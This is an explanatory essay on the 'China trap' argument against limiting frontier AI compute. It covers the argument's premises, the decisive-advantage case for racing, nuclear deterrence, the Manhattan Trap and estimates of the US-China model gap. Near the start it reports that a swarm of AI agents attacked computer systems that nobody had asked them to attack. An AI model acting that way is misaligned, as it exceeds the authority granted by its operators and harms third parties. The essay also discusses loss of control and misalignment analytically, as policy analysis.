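# The "China trap" argument against compute regulation, and the reply that AGI is not a weapon a state can control

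## What is the "China trap" argument?

The "China trap" argument is an objection to limits on the computing power that companies use to train the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Its advocates reason that if the United States and its allies adopt such limits, China will continue without them, build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and then be able to dominate everyone else. AGI means AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. On this view, regulation is a trap because a government that restrains its own companies only helps its rival. "China trap" is a descriptive label that few people use. People in Washington usually speak of "the AI race", and opponents of regulation often ask, "but what about China?" The similarly named "Manhattan Trap" is an argument against racing.

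Most of the argument appeared in a dispute in September 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and a swarm of AI agents from the rival company OpenAI had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Competitors who backed the call included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to the Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

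The next day, reporters at a golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, asked President Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down or face more regulation. According to Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026), Trump replied that the United States was leading China, and "frankly I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." He said guardrails were possible, but that "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reported a milder version of this argument from Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, who wanted "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away" but feared that the country would lose its edge over China, which "would be a national security threat."

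Trump cited competition with China in the same answer in which he denied the danger, while Johnson cited it even though he granted that there was a danger. Johnson's position is harder to answer because more evidence that AI is dangerous does not by itself refute it. Amodei is also drawn to this position. According to the summary of his essay in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), companies in democratic countries can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, and slowing further creates a security risk of its own. Both camps therefore worry about China but disagree about what that worry justifies.

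### What regulators would limit

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain, which is a higher bar than AGI. Neither definition covers whose wishes the system would follow. Developers train modern AI models instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. During training, a program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs score well on huge quantities of text, code and other tasks. Nobody can yet read those numbers and reliably predict what the finished model will do in a new situation.

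Alignment is the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. A system is unaligned, or misaligned, when either differs from that intention. Loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI can no longer correct or stop it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September, said on television that the companies were building a human-level or superhuman mind "without understanding what it wants", as Superville and Tang reported.

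Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. "Frontier compute" usually means these chips and the computing time on them, both for training the most advanced models and for running them afterwards. Governments focus on compute because it is the ingredient they can most easily control. Research ideas can be sent by email, and skilled engineers can change employers or countries, but chips are physical objects that very few firms can make. The best cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan does most of the advanced manufacturing, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits. A data centre full of these chips is also hard to hide because it draws as much electricity as a city.

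Limiting compute still does not fully limit capability. Kumari, drawing on reporting in *Fortune*, notes that Chinese companies have found ways to get more out of limited hardware. Kumari also cites a White House figure of 74 per cent for the US share of the world's compute. Any general rule about compute therefore falls mainly on American companies, which is one reason the China question comes up so quickly.

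Rules that work through compute differ a good deal in how much they slow anyone down:

| Measure | What it does | Whom it slows |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold | Companies must tell the government about training runs above a set amount of compute | Hardly anyone |
| Cap | Nobody may train a model with more than a set amount of compute | Developers at the frontier |
| Pause | Companies stop training more capable models | Frontier developers in every country that takes part |
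| Pacing | Companies continue below their maximum speed so that safety work can keep up | Frontier developers, to a degree that depends on the terms |
| Export control | A country refuses to sell advanced chips or chipmaking machines to a rival | The rival |

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 belonged in the top row. It required companies to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and the results of their safety tests, but it set no caps. The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold, 10²⁵ operations, above which developers have extra duties. Pacing, the measure at issue in September 2026, goes further, but Amodei said explicitly that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." Representative Ro Khanna of California did want a full pause on AI that improves itself, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political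 and competitive hurdles*.

A pause can be unilateral, binding one country, or mutual, binding several under an agreement. The China trap argument applies in its plain form only to a unilateral pause. Under a mutual pause China stops too, and the objection becomes a doubt about whether Beijing would keep its word. Some proposals start with a unilateral pause and aim for a mutual one. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) proposes that the United States pause its AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate a slowdown for both countries. Lifland was replying to a second essay by Amodei, from the end of November, in which Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and insisted that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

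### The five premises

Set out as steps, the argument has five premises:

1. Limits on frontier compute slow down the countries that adopt them.
2. China will not stop.
3. China therefore reaches AGI first.
4. Whoever reaches AGI first controls it and gains decisive power.
5. So limits leave the countries that adopt them worse off.

"Decisive power" here is what strategists call a decisive advantage, a margin large enough for one state to impose its will on all others.

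Advocates seldom state all five premises. In January 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, defended the repeal of Biden's order by saying that the order "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same" (quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). His remark covers premises 1 and 2, and the listener has to infer the other three.

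Premises 3 and 5 are conclusions that each depend on a further assumption. China overtakes only if the limits delay the United States by more than its lead. Premise 5 follows only if losing to China would be worse than the accidents that the limits might have prevented. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made that comparison openly in an order to bring AI into military systems, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). But Hegseth was speaking of military AI in general, and the comparison may come out differently for a system more capable than its operators.

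Critics go after different steps, and an objection to one of them often leaves the others standing.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor in China, disputes premise 1, arguing that well-designed rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty and drawing investment. His example is environmental standards in the car industry. Abiri acknowledges that much of the research comes from environmental regulation, and the inference to AI is loose. The argument gives some reason to doubt that every safety rule is a handicap, but little reason to doubt that a cap or a pause would be one, since those measures are meant to slow the adopter.

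People who think a bargain is possible dispute premise 2, that China will not stop. Coxon hoped that Chinese researchers, who face the same technical problems, would reach the same conclusion, and thought it "should be easy to cooperate" on slowing down together. Amodei is less optimistic. By Kumari's account, he thinks a broad agreement on the speed of AI development would be hard to reach because either side could gain so much by cheating. Others doubt that Beijing is racing toward AGI as Americans understand it. If they are right, China might keep building AI without pursuing that goal.

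Arbel and Tokson challenge premise 3 by stressing how fast AI knowledge spreads. Companies copy one another's published methods, hire one another's researchers and train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, so when the leader speeds up, its followers do too. An American slowdown would therefore leave China less to copy. But the same spread of knowledge means that China is likely to be close behind, so it would need a shorter American pause to overtake.

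Premise 4 makes one claim about power and another about control. Arbel and Tokson dispute the first. They write that the space race ended with the Moon landing, but AI has no such finish line. Weapons have historically spread to every state with the means to build them, and a lead would become permanent only if the leader used it to conquer or cripple its rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a widely read case for the opposite view in 2024, arguing that the survival of the free world was at stake.

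The objection to the claim about control is that an AGI, unlike a nuclear weapon or a stealth fighter, would choose its own actions. An unaligned AGI would threaten the state that built it along with everyone else. Someone who accepts this can concede premises 1 to 3 and still think that neither China nor the United States would gain anything by building AGI first.

The harms of racing bear on premise 5. Abiri, Arbel and Tokson argue that racing weakens safety work on both sides and leaves both less secure. But someone can reject the argument's conclusion and still take China into account. If negotiations failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China."

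### How the argument took hold in Washington

American fears of losing an AI race go back to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer, technology companies soon began using these fears to argue against regulation. In 2018, when Facebook was in the middle of a privacy scandal, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would cause American firms to fall behind Chinese ones.

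The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the argument to AI safety in a June 2023 essay. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes its central line, that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". Andreessen's reason was that China sees AI as a means of controlling its population and intends to spread that model abroad. In the same essay, Andreessen denied that AI could turn on anyone, writing that it has no goals and "doesn't want to kill you, because it's not alive." This denial supports the claim about China, because if AI is only a tool, the only question left is who owns it. Mollman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*, reported Andreessen's remark that the talks change once someone brings up China.

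The argument became an official recommendation in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* put a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI first on its list of proposals. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. They defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains, but added that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence. The specific steps they listed were long-term contracts for AI and data centre companies and a top defence priority rating for the supplies. Neither step addresses how to keep such a system under control.

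The Trump administration continued to treat AI as a race but redefined winning as gaining market share. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", called for fewer regulatory barriers and declared that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards." Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction, and that for Sacks victory meant a world that runs on American technology.

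"Whoever wins AI wins" can therefore mean two different things, and advocates do not always say which. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, is clearer than most, describing two ways to win, by supplying the freely downloadable models that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. Leavy argues that Amodei's plan would damage American chances of both. Premise 4 makes sense only if winning means reaching superintelligence first, because a country whose models everyone downloads gains influence and income but not the power to impose its will on all others.

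People who appeal to the same rivalry with China also disagree about chip controls, depending on what they think counts as winning. Biden's officials, several of whom took seriously the possibility that AGI was imminent, restricted chip sales to China in October 2022 to slow it down. Amodei wants those controls tightened. Nvidia calls them misguided, and Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own.

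By 2026 the argument was familiar enough to be used against discussion of AI safety itself. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists to urge cooperation on regulation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. The following week, as Transformer noted, the press reported that Bessent might lead official talks with Beijing about AI.

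In a September 2026 post quoted by The Straits Times, Sacks wrote that if the companies found their own unreleased models frightening, they should slow down by themselves and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". This conflicts with the China trap argument. A voluntary slowdown delays the companies as much as a compulsory one, so if a compulsory slowdown would let China reach AGI first, a voluntary one would too. Sacks's real objection was to regulation, which he suspected the leading companies wanted as a barrier against newer competitors.

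### Who gains from the argument

Critics also question the motives of companies that invoke competition with China. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, based its account on a forthcoming academic paper about how technology companies have used the China race to advance their own agenda. In one example, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website in 2024 opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." A group with funding from Meta ran television advertisements on the same theme. OpenAI's submission to the government on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and tied the rivalry to every request, including looser copyright rules for training data. In 2017, Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project"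 and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up, but one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

The links extend into government. Jacob Helberg was one of the twelve commissioners behind the 2024 report. He is an adviser to the head of Palantir, a defence software company, and is now a senior official at the State Department. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

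An argument can be right even when the people making it have a stake in it, and Transformer concedes that some advocates are sincere and have legitimate concerns. Dismissing everyone with a stake would also exclude nearly everyone in the debate, including people whose interests conflict. Nvidia profits from selling chips to China, Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that want to buy them, and Trump's allies accuse Amodei of seeking rules that would protect Anthropic's position. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving, which, under an earlier name, funded some of the think tanks behind Biden's chip policy.

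The number of people in Washington who say the United States is in a race to AGI is poor evidence that it is, because the lobbying record shows that some of them had a financial stake in the claim. The record also gives a reason to check, case by case, whether the policy an advocate wants follows from the premises. Often it does not. Sacks and Andreessen Horowitz invoked China against Biden's order, which required reports, and SB 1047, which required safety tests. Neither would have delayed American companies much, so premise 1 barely applies to them.

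## Why would it matter which country builds AGI first?

The stakes of the argument depend on premise 4, that whoever reaches AGI first gains decisive power. If the first country to build AGI gained only faster growth and more exports, the United States could accept coming second by a year or two, as countries often do with new technologies. Advocates of racing expect the winner to gain a decisive advantage, which by the definition in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) must also last indefinitely. This expectation rests on the assumption that the country that builds the system keeps control of it, which is a separate dispute.

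### How a short lead could become decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest case that it matters in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series from June 2024. He expects AGI to take over AI research. Developers could run huge numbers of automated researchers day and night, and these would design better systems that would do still better research. Aschenbrenner thinks this loop, called an intelligence explosion, could lead from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within months. In his account the decisive advantage comes from superintelligence, so someone who expects the loop to be slow has a reason to doubt that reaching AGI first would give a country that advantage.

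Governments would then set billions of these automated scientists and engineers to work on weapons. Aschenbrenner imagines the military progress of the twentieth century happening in less than ten years, with armies moving from horses and rifles to tanks in a couple of years and to nuclear missiles a couple of years later. Robots would take over physical labour, and the economy might grow by tens of per cent a year. The leading country could produce missile interceptors by the million and drones by the billion.

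Aschenbrenner illustrates what such a lead would mean in battle with the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years fought the world's fourth-largest army. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. If a century of progress takes a decade, a lead of two or three years would amount to 20 or 30 years of technological progress, the same gap as in 1991.

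If technology advanced at ten times the normal pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of normal progress, and an army five years behind can still fight. Aschenbrenner suggests that a lead of months might still be decisive if the intelligence explosion is very fast, because the first superintelligences could disable a rival's forces by hacking before anyone had built new weapons. The Gulf War is not evidence for this claim, but the argument may depend on it, because Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) put American models only "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones.

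Aschenbrenner contrasts superintelligence with stealth aircraft and hypersonic missiles. A country that falls behind in one or two such technologies can make up for it with strengths elsewhere. He argues that superintelligence would speed up work on every weapon at once, so the country in second place would have no other advantage to rely on. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who went further and compared a country that alone had superintelligence to the Conquistadors who overran the Aztecs. Smallpox and many thousands of local allies also helped the Conquistadors win.

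Unlike Iraq, China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. But Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would probably let a country destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could launch. Better sensors would find even the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage the weapons, and automated factories would make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

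### Why China in particular

A decisive advantage would be dangerous for any country to hold, but Aschenbrenner fears China gaining it most because it could make a dictatorship permanent. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police, who could refuse orders or join a coup. Robots built to obey would do neither, and AI systems could assess every citizen for signs of dissent. Aschenbrenner admits he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, but he points to the detention of a million Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms and the threats against Taiwan. He wants the lead to go to societies that can correct their mistakes because he doesn't know which values are right, and he denies that his case depends on democracies having better ones.

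Anthropic shares the worry about a state that no longer needs human enforcers, and its paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has closed the gaps in its chip controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China doesn't get the abilities released in the United States in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to set the rules for AI. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China uses them faster in its economy and armed forces. Chinese hackers get further into critical infrastructure abroad, while Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap AI across the developing world.

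Neither scenario involves conquest. Anthropic, like Arbel and Tokson, describes a contest with no finish line, over the quality of models, their use at home, their sale abroad and political stability. This is a weaker version of premise 4, and the evidence for it is better. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview can find software flaws and combine them into an attack by itself. With its help, the developers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to break into American infrastructure. That kind of advantage is valuable, but a government could reasonably give up some of it for safety.

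Aschenbrenner and Anthropic also want a lead for safety reasons. Aschenbrenner thinks a country two years ahead could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure it could trust its systems, while a country two months ahead would have no time to spare. On this reasoning, a lead is valuable partly because it lets a country slow down, and a government that refused ever to slow down would lose that benefit.

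### Would nuclear deterrence still work?

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, doubts that even superintelligence could overcome nuclear weapons. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND Corporation collection, he argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because a state can use them on an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion.

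Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker side can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. The winner of an AI race, however rich and inventive, could not safely invade a country that could raise the risk of nuclear war in this way.

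To overcome nuclear deterrence, AI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike has to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time, in thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse under real conditions. If 1,000 independent steps each worked 99.9 per cent of the time, they would all work together only about 37 per cent of the time. An attacker could build in backups, but its leaders would still be risking their country on an untested plan.

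Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon suggests that a state that doubted it could rely on its missiles could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or hide them on the seabed. Russia appears to have worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly out of concern about American missile defences. If new sensors made submarines easy to find at sea, the nuclear powers could move them into lakes. They could also add decoys, put their codes on paper and disconnect launch systems from outside networks. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash the officers in charge, but thinks nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in that case.

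Much of this depends on how long it takes to field a new capability. Fearon points out that a new weapon needs factories, training and thousands of small decisions, so a defender could adapt while the attacker was still building. Aschenbrenner expects automated industry to shorten that delay, and Anthropic says that a government could field a new ability in hacking or targeting within weeks. That may be realistic for software, but disarming a nuclear state would also take sensors across whole oceans and enormous numbers of drones, which a rival might notice in time to respond.

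Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that anyone can settle in advance whether the attack would succeed. They compare people who speculate about it to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, and it applies equally to Aschenbrenner, who is confident the attack would succeed, and Fearon, who is confident it would fail.

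Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are also unsure whether deterrence would hold, and consider both cases. If it holds, the winner of the race can win wars over places that its rival would not risk nuclear war to defend, but it does not rule the world. If the United States lost the race, it probably could not stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but it could still protect its own territory. If deterrence seems about to fail, threatened states may resort to "dead hand" systems, which launch nuclear weapons automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order. Accidental nuclear war then becomes more likely, no matter who is ahead.

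The China trap argument is about what happens if the United States is second to build AGI. The American nuclear arsenal is one of the two largest and is spread across land, sea and air, which makes it among the hardest to destroy. Fearon's objection is therefore especially strong against the fear that China would conquer the United States or dictate terms to it. The objection is much weaker for Taiwan and the many other countries that have no nuclear weapons.

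### How long would a lead last?

Even a large lead is of little use if it disappears before the leader can exploit it. A model's weights, the numbers produced by training, can be copied like any other file, and whoever copies them has the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), argue that current security cannot stop states from stealing weights. They picture AI progress as a series of capability levels. The leader would have to get far ahead to gain a decisive advantage, but a competent rival could keep catching up by stealing the leader's latest model.

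Aschenbrenner also warns of theft, writing that China could trivially infiltrate American AI companies and that someone could pass on the essential research ideas in a one-hour call. He proposes strict security at the companies. Anthropic puts more emphasis on chips, because a rival with too few of them can't make full use of what it steals. But if leads are this hard to protect, a Chinese lead might not last either, and coming second would harm the United States less than the argument implies.

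In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks advocates of racing what the United States would do next if it reached AGI a year or two before China. Once China's leaders saw that AGI was possible, they would start a crash programme. The United States could sabotage that programme, bomb it, persuade China to stop by offering it a share of the technology, or enjoy a year of rapid growth while China caught up. Branwen thinks the people who built the atomic bomb should have asked themselves the same question. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union while the American monopoly lasted. In theory, an attack could have preserved American nuclear supremacy, but it was never going to happen, and the monopoly ended in 1949.

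Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal as soon as it is clear that the United States will win. China would accept limits on superintelligence in return for a share of the benefits and a guarantee that nobody would interfere in its affairs. But China would have to trust a promise it could not enforce. *Demonstrating Restraint* covers ways to make such promises more believable, including writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for how AI models should behave, but a government with a decisive advantage could rewrite those specifications later.

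If no deal is possible, force is the remaining way to stop the rival from catching up. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, examined whether AGI could lead to preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects its position to be worse later. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, found that states were relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. If that is right, the most dangerous period might begin after a country has won the race to AGI.

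### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. For the sake of argument, they accept that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They add that the advantage would have to arrive suddenly to be decisive, because gradual progress would give rivals time to match it or interfere.

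A Chinese government that believed all this would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence. It could either submit or attack American data centres and chip factories before the project succeeded. Katzke and Futerman think it might choose cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even a few small nuclear weapons, in the hope that the United States would not respond with all-out nuclear war. In one war game they cite, countries that had fallen behind in an AI race regularly went to war. Aschenbrenner concedes that the motive to attack would be strong, writing that at least at first "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous."

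Better security does not remove the problem, because China has more reason to attack if its spies cannot steal the research. If they can, China keeps up and the race gains the United States little. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to avoid a serious risk of war and reject each. China might fail to grasp what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to hurry. The United States might hide its progress, but this would be difficult for a project that used so much electricity and employed so many well-known researchers. Or China might expect to win, but this would require a race so close that neither side had time for safety. They conclude that both governments would do better to hold back together, provided each could check that the other was doing so.

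Several scholars doubt that a nuclear-armed state would start such a war. Rendall and colleagues expect political leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine either power attacking the other over an activity that looks harmless. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the RAND collection, suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, and then to steal the results and put them to better use. He adds that crippling the American AI industry by physical attack would take more than a few small strikes, so an attacker would have to consider American retaliation. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms.

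Some of these replies hold only as long as leaders do not believe that building AGI first brings a decisive advantage. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that doubts about whether today's methods will lead to superintelligence seem more common among influential people in China than in the United States. A visible intelligence explosion could persuade the doubters. RAND research quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2025) puts the odds of attack highest when leaders expect explosive growth and a lasting military advantage for whoever is first. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and add that an AI race would worsen tensions over Taiwan and its chip factories.

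A government could believe that AGI would give the winner a decisive advantage and still hold back if it expected an attack to fail. But the more advocates of racing persuade people that the winner will dominate everyone else, the stronger China's motive to stop the United States from winning. Fearon's objection weakens both the case for racing and the Manhattan Trap, because a country that trusts its nuclear deterrent has less reason to race and less reason to attack. Critics of racing therefore cannot fully rely on both Fearon's objection and the Manhattan Trap. Mueller's warning partly connects the two, because the risk of war depends on what leaders believe about AGI, and they may be wrong.

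### Power at home

A system that could defeat the Chinese armed forces could also overpower every institution in the United States. Katzke and Futerman point out that a decisive advantage would in practice belong to the few people who ran the system, at a company or a security agency, and would make a coup far easier. In a shorter version of their argument, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they ask how courts could enforce a ruling against such people and predict that the usual limits on executive power would become "merely advisory."

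One safeguard would be an AGI that refused illegal orders, as soldiers should. Somebody would have to decide which orders were illegal, and a secret crash programme would leave the public and Congress little time to take part in that decision. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises on how the US government might respond to AGI. Participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

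Advocates of racing can reply that the comparison still favours the United States, which would start with elections, independent courts and competing companies, while China would start with one-party rule. Aschenbrenner rests his hopes on "the wisdom of the Framers" of the US Constitution. Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be preferable to Chinese dominance if the United States stayed democratic, but doubt that it would. Aschenbrenner's plan to stop spies from stealing the research adds to that doubt, because it would probably put the research in fewer hands.

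## Would a Western slowdown let China take the lead?

Premise 3, that China would reach AGI first, depends on how far ahead American models are and how much of that lead a particular compute limit would use up. Estimates of the lead in 2026 range from almost nothing to about nine months, mostly because people measure different things.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to the research group Epoch AI. The group scores models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. For each day, it calculates how long ago the best American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model did that day. The gap was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4 after 14 months, and has been as narrow as four months.

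Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, and Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Fortune* that China had nearly caught up. The figure compares scores on Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 and ByteDance's best scored 1,464, according to The Next Web (2026).

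Arena scores work like chess ratings, where only the difference between two ratings matters. The 39-point gap is 2.7 per cent of 1,464, but that percentage would change if the scale started at another number. By the standard chess formula, the gap means that voters would choose the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that voters also preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper version, about 56 per cent of the time, although the mini models do quite a bit worse on some other tests. Two models can therefore get similar shares of the vote even when their abilities differ greatly. The Next Web contrasts the 2.7 per cent with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in 2023, but those were differences in benchmark scores, so the comparison can't show how fast China caught up.

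Epoch AI's figure probably understates the American lead, because it dates models by their public release. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. The analysis therefore adds two months to the American lead, making it about nine months, but the two months are the writer's personal estimate.

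The gap also changes over time. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind. Its estimate for most of 2025 was six to ten months, as NDTV reported. By late November the best American model scored 65 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese one scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap might grow to nine months. But Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in ways that slightly disadvantaged Chinese models, so the new scoring explains part of the widening.

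Some of the change in the measured gap also comes from the timing of releases. Under Epoch AI's method, the gap grows by a day every day until a Chinese company releases a better model, and then it drops suddenly. Benchmarks may also make the trailing company look closer than it is. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they trail, and concludes that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is probably good at a narrower range of tasks than its American competitors.

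All these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from a forward-looking gap, the time China will need to reach today's best American model. A government considering a slowdown needs the forward-looking number, which is harder to estimate because it depends on how many chips Chinese companies can get and how much they can learn from American models.

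### What copying is worth

American companies increasingly improve their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and learns from the ones that work. This takes a lot of compute. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a follower acquire many of the same skills at much lower cost. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model. Anthropic found that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

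ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider close behind the leader faces less wind. Distillation is one kind. Chinese companies can also steal secrets, read about techniques that others have already tested, and buy specialised training data months later at a lower price.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has estimated how much distillation helps Chinese companies catch up. According to ChinaTalk, it first compared compute. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. The institute then used evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments to estimate that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5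 months are close to the gap that Epoch AI observes.

A sixteenfold increase in compute is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months in this estimate. Copying through distillation is worth two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

Other estimates support this. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a follower's compute go several times further, though probably not ten times. Epoch also shows how thin the evidence is. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, the savings were several-fold on a science test and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test, so the estimate depends heavily on the test used.

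The numbers also fit together less well after ChinaTalk's own correction. If the true lead is nine months and the American compute advantage is worth 13, copying recovers only four months. But ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months, which is consistent with a nine-month lead only if the compute advantage is worth well over 13.

Moonshot, one of the companies Anthropic has accused, denies that its Kimi K3 model owed its gains to distillation and credits changes to the model's design. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before adding restrictions. The answer matters for the China trap argument because the less Chinese companies depend on distillation, the less an American slowdown would hold them back.

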